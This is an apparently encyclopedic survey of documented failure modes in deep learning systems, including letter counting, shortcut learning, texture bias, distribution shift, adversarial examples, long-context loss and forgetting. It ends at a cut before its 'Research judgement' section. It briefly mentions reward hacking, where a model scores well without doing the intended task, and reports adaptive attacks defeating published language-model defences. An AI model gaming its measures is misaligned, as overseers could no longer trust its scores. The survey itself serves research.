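# Failure modes and limitations of deep learning systems: how they are documented, tested and used to set research priorities

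## What a limitation is, and what it can be fundamental to

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. It has become the usual way to make programs that recognise images, translate, write text and code, or interpret the road for a self-driving car. These programs fail, often in ways that recur from one system to the next, and researchers have documented the failures extensively and argue about their causes. The main dispute is whether a given failure is inherent in the approach or will go away with better training, more computing power or more careful use. The answer helps a laboratory decide whether to collect more data, build a bigger model or look for a different design.

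### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through successive layers. Training sets the weights, which start out random. It runs examples through the network and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far each output is from the desired one. A procedure called gradient descent calculates small changes to the weights that would lower the loss, makes them, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the network fits its training examples and, if training goes well, handles new ones too.

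Most language models use an architecture (a plan of layers and connections) called the transformer. Its distinctive part, attention, lets the computation at one position in a text draw on other positions. Text enters the transformer in pieces called tokens. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, describe tokens as a compromise between whole words, which would require choosing from an enormous vocabulary at each step, and single letters, which would multiply the number of steps. Tokens are therefore common strings of characters. For instance, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry".

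In pretraining, the model receives stretches of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and the loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that did. To generate text, software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. For a context C and weights θ, the probability of a continuation x₁…xₙ is a product of single steps:

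p(x₁…xₙ | C) = P_θ(x₁ | C) × P_θ(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × P_θ(xₙ | C, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Everything the model has already written is part of its input for the next step, so the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, called the chain of thought, can serve as a scratchpad.

Pretraining produces a text predictor. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes further training on good answers (fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and receives the result of each action as new input. Developers plan the size of pretraining runs with scaling laws, empirical curves showing that loss falls smoothly with more weights, data and computing power. These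 curves describe average loss and do not predict whether any particular kind of mistake will disappear.

### Errors, failure modes and limitations

A failure mode is a kind of error that a system makes repeatedly under conditions that can be stated, and it takes repeated trials to distinguish one from an isolated error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and sampled six answers to each. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a family counted as correct only if a model answered each variant correctly four out of four times, those five models' average fell to 85.8% of families.

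The errors behind that drop must be concentrated on particular prompts, which is the pattern a failure mode produces. If they were random slips spread evenly across the prompts, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), and the observed figure is far higher. Visual perception alone accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

A limitation is a failure mode that persists when the system is tested fairly and used well. Both conditions rule out many apparent failures. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 prompt families that people could solve easily and discarded 115 because they had ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. They also gave the models no tools, which kept tools from affecting the measurement but leaves open how many of the remaining failures would persist with a code interpreter or an image-cropping program.

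### Fundamental to what?

Researchers often call lasting limitations "fundamental", but the word is only meaningful if they also say what is held fixed. For example, a language model whose training data end in June cannot report the result of a July election, however the question is worded, if its weights are frozen and it has no access to outside information. The same model no longer has this limitation if it can use a search engine. The limitation is therefore fundamental to models with frozen weights and no outside information, but not to the transformer.

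A limitation is fundamental to a particular feature if no change elsewhere can remove it while that feature stays fixed. Otherwise, it is incidental to that feature. One well-checked success in removing the limitation while keeping the feature is enough to show that it is incidental. Showing that it is fundamental is harder, because the claim covers every possible change elsewhere, including those nobody has tried. Repeated failures make the claim more plausible, but establishing it takes a proof, or at least a cause understood well enough to rule out other fixes.

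The features that people can change form a rough ladder, from the cheapest to the deepest.

| Feature | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reword the question; ask for steps before the answer | Any user |
| Tools | Let the model run code or search | Users and developers of products |
| Post-training | Fine-tune on worked examples | Anyone with access to the weights |
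| Data | Add rare driving scenes or spelled-out words | Whoever can pay for new training |
| Objective | Fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token | Whoever can pay for new training |
| Architecture | Feed in characters instead of tokens | Research groups, at small size first |
| Scale | Increase weights, data and computing power together | At the frontier, a few firms |
| Gradient descent | Find the program by some other means | Researchers outside deep learning as it stands |

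The order of the rungs is not strict, because scaling up needs no new idea but costs more than most experiments with architecture. But the ladder is useful because anyone who claims that a limitation is permanent has to say which rung it is fundamental to.

### Letter counting on the ladder

In 2024 many language models gave the wrong number when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, gives the popular explanation that the model received the word as tokens, never as a sequence of letters. If this explanation were complete, miscounting would be fundamental to tokens, and therefore to a part of the architecture.

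Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o, the best of them, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the others made mistakes on more than half. But the pattern of mistakes fitted the popular explanation badly. GPT-4o's errors correlated at 0.50 with the number of repeated letters in a word and at only 0.19 with the number of tokens.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the simpler fixes for letter counting on 500 words. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of cases, and rewording the question brought no improvement. Asking it to reason before answering raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Models trained for programming also solved the counting tasks when asked to write Python code. Fine-tuning on the task raised the smaller Llama 3's accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%, but lowered its accuracy at counting the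 distinct letters in a word from 57.8% to 35.0%.

Evidence conflicts on the popular explanation that language models miscount letters because of tokenization. Xu and Ma forced words into single-character tokens and saw no noticeable gain. By contrast, *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports that GPT-4 still miscounted letters in short words when it used a chain of thought, and argues that even a perfect counter will err if it lacks information about what its tokens contain. The conflict is partly due to method. Uzan and Pinter (2025) point out in *CharBench* that splitting words with extra characters gives a model input unlike its training text, so a poor result does not show how a model trained on characters would do. They left the words intact and measured correlations across seven models. For counting a letter, correctness barely correlated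 with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average) and correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.31). For finding a letter's position, longer tokens were associated with more errors.

Token boundaries do seem to matter for a related task, giving the length of a string. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, so length may explain some of the drop. But random strings of matched length, which split into smaller tokens, were generally easier than English words, which suggests that having more letters inside each token makes the task harder.

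A model that works on tokens can still, in principle, count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof. The number of r's in a word equals the sum of the numbers of r's in its tokens, and because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the count for every token and add. For "strawberry" the sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The proof concerns expressivity, meaning which functions a network could compute with some setting of its weights. It does not cover learnability, meaning which functions training actually finds. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied trained models of 2 to 9 billion weights that scored close to chance when they had to answer in one token. Simple classifiers could read the correct count from the early and middle layers, so tokenization had not removed the information, but components in the last layers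 then lowered the probability of the correct count.

Larger models within that range did no better. But in the newer Qwen3.5 family, Larni and colleagues found that accuracy on string length rose with model size, from 0.698 at 2 billion weights to 0.880 at 9 billion and 0.958 at 27 billion. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks differ.

On this evidence, miscounting letters is not fundamental to tokens or to the transformer, since a strong model can keep both and avoid nearly all of these errors by using a chain of thought or a line of code. The most persistent problem is that models of a given size and training count poorly when they answer immediately. A correct answer about "strawberry" does not show that this weakness has gone, because training on a single question can remove one error without removing the failure mode. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language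 Modeling* (2026) collects examples from November 2025 in which leading models got the famous strawberry question right but slight variants wrong, along with signs that developers had trained models on that question. TechRadar (2026) reported that when OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced in April 2026 that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry", users tried "cranberry" and it failed.

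### How researchers sort failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the first comprehensive survey of its subject, sorts failures differently, into three classes. Fundamental failures are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain, such as moral judgement or mathematical word problems. Robustness issues appear when a model that performs well does worse after a small change that leaves the task the same, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question.

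A failure can be tested for membership of the robustness class by making the change named in the definition and seeing what happens, but the fundamental class has no such test, and failures are placed in it mostly because of the causes researchers have proposed. The survey includes counting because much of the work it covers attributes the failure to tokens, the way transformers encode position, and the make-up of training data. Yet it also cites Fu and colleagues and Xu and Ma, whose results are evidence against tokens as the main cause. The class also includes cognitive biases, which the survey traces to the pretraining data, the transformer's one-way attention, and post-training on the judgements of biased raters. These causes are at three different levels, and a bias that came only from the raters should be fixable by using different raters. Song and colleagues concede that the causes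 of some failures are not fully analysed, including failures to combine several facts into one inference, which they elsewhere call a fundamental weakness. A few of their cases have stronger support, such as the reversal curse (a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A"), which a differently trained transformer did not show.

The same habit turns up in single experiments. In May 2026 Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, a task that does not depend on the letters inside a token. Each variant counted reliably up to a certain length, which differed between variants, and then began guessing, often giving round numbers such as 500. Extra reasoning barely helped. Dai and Fan call this a fundamental limitation, but their prompts offered no external memory, and newer models often counted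 further. The results therefore support only the claim that the tested models have a finite counting range without external memory. Testing whether that range is fundamental to the architecture would require a different experiment.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), who work on driving safety, draw a simpler distinction in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They separate limitations that come from a network's nature, meaning its intrinsic architectural properties, from those that come from its nurture, such as biased data, too little training or poor labels. This is useful in practice because better data can often fix a nurture problem. Deciding which category a limitation belongs to still takes judgement, and they acknowledge that a lack of explainability may come from either. The definition of a limitation that they adopt also requires it to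 be "inherent to the technology of DNNs" (deep neural networks), which fits badly with a fault that better labels would fix.

Loose usage matters more as the literature grows. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from almost 250,000 papers dated between January 2022 and March 2025. Filtering by keyword and having a language model rate the abstracts narrowed these to 14,648 that discuss limitations of large language models. By early 2025 such papers made up more than 30% of all papers on language models. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, ahead of generalization, hallucination, bias and security. These figures measure how much attention limitations receive. In a sample of 445 papers rated by hand, 169 mentioned a limitation only briefly, for instance to justify a new method, and nine dealt with nothing else.

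Judging any of these failures starts with a record of what goes wrong and under which conditions, in systems ranging from image classifiers to agents. The next steps are to measure the failure, check that the test itself is not at fault, and compare results across larger and newer models. Researchers can then look for a cause by changing the training and examining the inside of the network. If someone offers a proof that the failure must occur, its assumptions need to be read as closely as its conclusion. False statements that a model presents as fact are a good case for trying all of these steps together. The track record of earlier claims that a failure was permanent shows how much to trust a new one, which in turn affects whether research should prioritize failures or further capabilities.

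## Documented failures: wrong cues, changed conditions and adversarial inputs

A researcher who sees a network repeat a mistake should first check whether others have described it, because a known failure comes with tests, attempted fixes and evidence about its cause. Networks of every kind can rely on the wrong cues, lose accuracy when conditions change, and give wrong answers after tiny deliberate changes to their input. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, because researchers can alter a picture in a controlled way and show the same picture to people.

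### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separately reported failures under this name.

An invented example shows how a shortcut forms. A developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss fastest. The difference between green and yellow is much easier to extract from pixels than the outline of an animal seen from many angles, so the network learns the background first. The background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training photographs correctly. Only the other 5% still push the weights towards anything else, and the network can memorise those. The developer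 then tests the network on new photographs from the same source.

| Test photographs | Share of the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 95% | 99% |
| Swapped background (cow on sand, camel on grass) | 5% | 30% |
| All | 100% | about 96% |

The network does worse than chance on photographs with swapped backgrounds, because the ground it relies on is associated with the wrong animal. Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness. A network that didn't use the ground and classified 95% of both kinds of photograph correctly would score slightly lower overall, so a developer comparing only overall accuracy would choose the worse network.

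Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital was a useful cue in training but didn't help with X-rays from elsewhere.

The best-supported cause of shortcuts is the combination of data and objective. Using any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, and if every cow in the training set stood on grass, a rule about grass and a rule about cows would have the same loss. A given shortcut is therefore usually not inherent to the architecture, and adding enough images of cows on beaches removes this one. Shortcuts remain common in late 2026 because developers can remove only those they know about, and they have no general method for listing them all in advance.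 Reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, is closely related.

### Texture and shape

Surface texture is the best-studied suspect. Researchers had commonly assumed that image networks recognise objects by shape, until Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed that texture matters more. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across an image, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Their test used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had to answer quickly, which *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes as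 a way to keep the comparison with networks fair. The score was

shape preference = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored about 96% and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, about 22%. When the team retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, its score rose to 81%. This suggested that the preference depended heavily on training data. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) later reported 87% for a very large transformer that applies attention to patches of an image.

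The score can make a network look better than it is, because it ignores every answer that names neither object. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* gives figures for five strong networks. When images showed only an object's outer contour and a conflicting texture, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape preference of 56%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials. The tests differed because people were told to name the shape, but the networks identified either the shape or the texture in only 62% of trials.

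A high score also does not show which aspect of shape a network uses. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) distinguishes local features from global structure, the overall arrangement of an object's parts. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that a trained network recognised some silhouettes but no outline drawings or glass figurines. They concluded that such networks detect some local shape features but miss the global form.

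Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made the main challenge to the original measurement in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed pictures also carried colour and pieces of contour, and that it took up more area than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants also chose their answers by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts global shape, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shape. With the 6 × 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

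Their title claims more than these numbers support. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so the two losses of accuracy are not directly comparable. The result for the 3 × 3 grid is easier to interpret. A network that loses so little accuracy when an object's large pieces change places cannot depend much on their arrangement, which fits what Baker and colleagues found.

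Researchers still disagree about whether convolution itself causes the texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that small filters favour local detail and that pooling, which merges neighbouring values, discards the positions that define a shape. Kayyam trained small networks on striped squares and dotted circles, so that either cue was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam then swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. But a plain network with no convolution and a vision transformer also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also provides a counterexample, a convolutional ResNet-50 trained in a way that imitated the development of human vision. It showed a stronger shape preference than every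 other contemporary model in the comparison and came close to the human level. Kayyam replies that fixes of this kind change behaviour but leave the mechanism intact, so the bias returns when conditions change.

In a study published in *iScience*, Kato, He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks at identifying objects in altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026), the versions included black silhouettes, patches of texture with no outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of the object. When only the overall silhouette could identify the object, all the networks did worse than people.

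A month earlier, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had reported nearly the opposite in *More Accurate, Less Human*. On 80 silhouettes, 34 of their 45 models were more accurate than the human observers. Differences in method may explain much of the conflict. Athreya and Malladi offered 16 categories, compared with the New York team's 48, and their human data came from experiments by Geirhos and colleagues in which people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Their 45 models also included 23 commercial ones, such as Anthropic's Claude.

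Athreya and Malladi also asked whether models make mistakes on the same pictures as people, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Only four of the 34 models matched the consistency between two people. The typical model among the other 30 reached 78% of that level.

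A strong preference for texture is therefore not inherent to the convolutional architecture, at least as the original test measures it, and training is the best-supported cause. Weak use of global shape has lasted longer. The newest general models may have overcome this weakness on simple silhouettes, but they have not overcome it for shape in general. Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines.

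### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can lower accuracy without any change to the network. If the share of photographs with swapped backgrounds rose from 5% to 50%, the cow-and-camel classifier's accuracy would fall from about 96% to 64.5% (0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 30%). Shift does damage partly because networks rely on shortcuts and partly because training constrains a network only where there are examples. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a common type of network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. Training does not check whether those formulas are right for inputs far from the training data.

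Even a small change in the test data can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. The most harmful kinds of change depend on the field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images rely on colour and networks for satellite images rely on texture, so a change in colour calibration would probably hurt the medical networks more.

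The largest improvement came from broader training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It matched an older ImageNet network's 76.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but recognised 60.2% of sketches, compared with 25.2% for the older network. Part of that gain came from the many sketches on the internet, which meant that sketches were no longer a shift from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP models did much worse on drawings and other non-photographic images when such images were removed from a web-scale training set.

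Gaps in training data are thus the best-supported cause of this failure, which now occurs mainly in conditions that are rare even in very large datasets. Pavlitska and colleagues cite unusual driving scenes and rate the resulting risk to automated vehicles as high. They recommend varied training data and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Changing the models themselves may also help. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that adjusting vision models to organise concepts more as people do made them more robust and better at generalising.

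### Underspecification

Underspecification means that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test and about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated pictures. They found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease, which did equally well on the standard test but differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training.

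This happens because more than one solution can fit the training data and pass the test. Networks can represent a great many solutions. Freeborn cites an experiment in which networks with millions of weights fitted completely random labels perfectly, although networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. Some solutions that fit real labels rely on the background and others on the animal, and the random seed can affect which one a network learns.

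A distribution shift is a change in the world, and underspecification means that developers cannot tell from the usual score which model will cope with it. More data from the same source mostly does not solve this problem, but a test aimed at the differences between models can. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that several leading models of the visual system seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differed when neuroscientists used them to synthesise images intended to control how neurons fired. Such stress tests work only for differences that somebody has thought to look for, so underspecification remains normal in training. It is also hard to measure in the largest models, because training dozens of copies of one would be too expensive.

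### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network produce a wrong output. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples exist for image, speech and language models, and they can be physical objects. One threat that Pavlitska and colleagues analyse is a sticker on a vehicle that makes a driving system detect an empty road.

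One explanation for why adversarial inputs work is that many tiny effects add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a small change to any one of them moves the network's score for "dog" by 0.0001. Random changes mostly cancel out, giving a typical total of about 0.04, but changes that all push the score in the same direction add up to 15. A deliberate pattern can therefore fool the network when random noise of the same strength usually would not. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that this weakness may be intrinsic to networks that draw nearly linear boundaries through spaces with very many dimensions.

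This arithmetic does not explain why networks are sensitive to such patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns are real regularities in the data, useful for prediction but meaningless to people. They altered pictures slightly so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the wrong class the network had given it, and trained a new network only on these pictures. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet the new network correctly classified 63% of unaltered test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. It could only have learned to do this from the slight alterations.

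Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful when used in the same way, so some adversarial examples are flaws in a particular network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that patterns that help a classifier trained on labels are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. This suggests that the patterns partly reflect the training objective. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues still shows that at least some adversarial examples exploit genuine statistical information. It also fits the MIT work that Trafton (2023) described in *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, in which vision and hearing models responded identically to inputs with very different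 features.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used it to reach 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, where the best networks label nearly every unaltered picture correctly. They estimated human accuracy on the attacked pictures at about 90%. People fell short of 100% because some alterations had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer applied. Using scaling laws, they projected that network accuracy would also level off near 90%, but that reaching this level with larger models and more data would take an impractical amount of computing power.

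Results for language models, where attacks consist of text, have been mixed. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that letting reasoning models use more computation before answering made many attacks fail more often, with important exceptions. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

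Adversarial weakness is thus the least resolved of these failures. The best-supported explanation is that models rely on faint patterns that predict labels well but that people do not use, and the large number of inputs amplifies the effect. Changes to training have reduced the weakness but not removed it. People still classify most of the altered pictures correctly, so the pictures usually still contain enough information for a correct answer.

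## Documented failures: memory, long work and conduct in language models and agents

Unlike an image classifier, which labels one picture at a time, a language model may have to use a whole case file, and an agent may work on one project for hours or days. Some of their failures appear only with long inputs, long tasks or repeated training. The best-known failure of language models is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. Others concern what information models can use, retain and learn, how well they judge their own work, and whether they follow the rules of a task.

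### Long inputs

A context window is the largest input a model can take, measured in tokens. Some models accept a million tokens, but accuracy often falls well before the limit. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, and varied the position of the one that held the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 30% when the document was in the middle, and the pattern appeared in six model families. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse with the answer in the middle than with no documents.

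Finding one odd sentence in unrelated text soon became easy for the best models. Finding an answer is harder when the input is full of hard distractors, which are passages on the right topic that do not contain the answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the length of the input fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, filling the rest with a repeated sentence or random Wikipedia passages. At 128,000 tokens, the first few hard distractors caused most of the loss of accuracy. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss had occurred when hard distractors made up only 10% of the filler, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline.

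Their explanation starts from how attention works. It gives every token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by the total, so all tokens compete for a fixed amount of weight. The share that goes to the passage with the answer is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

Here p is the proportion of distractors that are hard. Relative to the answer passage, the distractors' combined weight would be a if they were all easy and b if they were all hard, and c covers everything else, such as the question. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve information, a token in a hard distractor received about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler. At p = 0.1, hard distractors therefore account for about 97% of the distractors' weight. Making the first 10% of distractors hard multiplies the distractors' combined weight by about 35, while making the rest hard multiplies it by only about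 ten more, when the answer passage's share of the weight is already small.

Both a and b also grow with the number of distractor tokens, so the formula predicts that longer inputs do harm too. When Gao and colleagues shortened inputs from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whether they removed hard distractors or random passages. The type of passage removed mattered only at 27,000 tokens, where hard distractors made up 3% of one input and 97% of the other. A filter that removes most misleading documents but leaves some may therefore help mainly by shortening the input.

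The attention account has a weak point. Sharpening the model's attention should have favoured the answer passage, but accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. The team suggests that the change disrupted a model trained with the normal setting. The result leaves open whether lost attention causes the errors or only accompanies them, a question that *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also raises. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) emphasises the single strongest distractor. If each irrelevant passage had a 0.1% chance of outscoring the right one, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent passages did so.

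The size of the loss varies a lot between models. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages over many turns of conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped fairly well with inputs above 100,000 tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse in later turns. All four are transformers, so the architecture does not make a loss as large as the weaker pair's inevitable. Limiting Claude Sonnet 4's input to about the length of a short document improved its results, but it still did much worse than on single requests. However, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models still use the middle of an input, though poorly, so cutting the middle can remove the answer.

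### Learning after training

Training a model on material that it struggles to handle as a long input can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then learned to add two and lost most of its ability to add one. The same weights support many abilities, and the training loss on new examples includes no penalty for damaging old abilities. The fine-tuning that improved Llama 3's letter counting but worsened its counting of distinct letters may be a mild case.

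An early remedy adds the missing penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained on

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. Important weights become expensive to move and the others stay free.

Forgetting is still severe in language models that train without such protection. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 11% when the researchers updated only the memory entries most specific to the new facts.

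*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts a worked example in a model's prompt, then uses the resulting behaviour to train the same model without the example. Because the model trains on its own outputs, its behaviour changes less than when it is trained to imitate text from another source. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at earlier ones, though this is still far less than a person learns over years in a job.

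Loss of plasticity, a separate problem, is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of picture. With ordinary training, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the level a network without intermediate layers could reach. Many units had stopped responding to any input. Continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values kept the network learning. The problem therefore depends on the training procedure and is not inherent to neural networks, though nobody has shown that the remedy works at the size of a frontier language model.

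Developers mostly avoid both problems by freezing a model's weights on release and supplying new information through search, notes or the next model. For example, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no knowledge of a recently published training method, while their successors, trained on later data, apparently recalled its details.

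### Data efficiency

Language models need far more text than children do. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words before age 13, a ratio of about 100,000 to one. This ratio exaggerates the difference in some respects, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and because children also see, touch and talk to people.

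The BabyLM Challenge allows a fairer comparison because it fixes the data and tests mainly language. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported the first round, in which teams trained models on at most 100 million words. The winning entries did better on the challenge's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams presented simple text before difficult text, as a parent might, but this mostly failed to help, so the order probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

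More computing power can replace some data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained larger models with repeated passes over the text and stronger limits on weight size, then averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that this recipe would need about a fifth as much data as a standard one. That reduction would be large for a laboratory running out of text, but it would close only a small part of a 100,000-fold gap. Models now seem able to learn grammar from a child-sized amount of text, but not to gain a child's breadth of understanding from it. Researchers have not agreed how much of the difference comes from the architecture, the objective or the lack of other senses.

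### Research judgement

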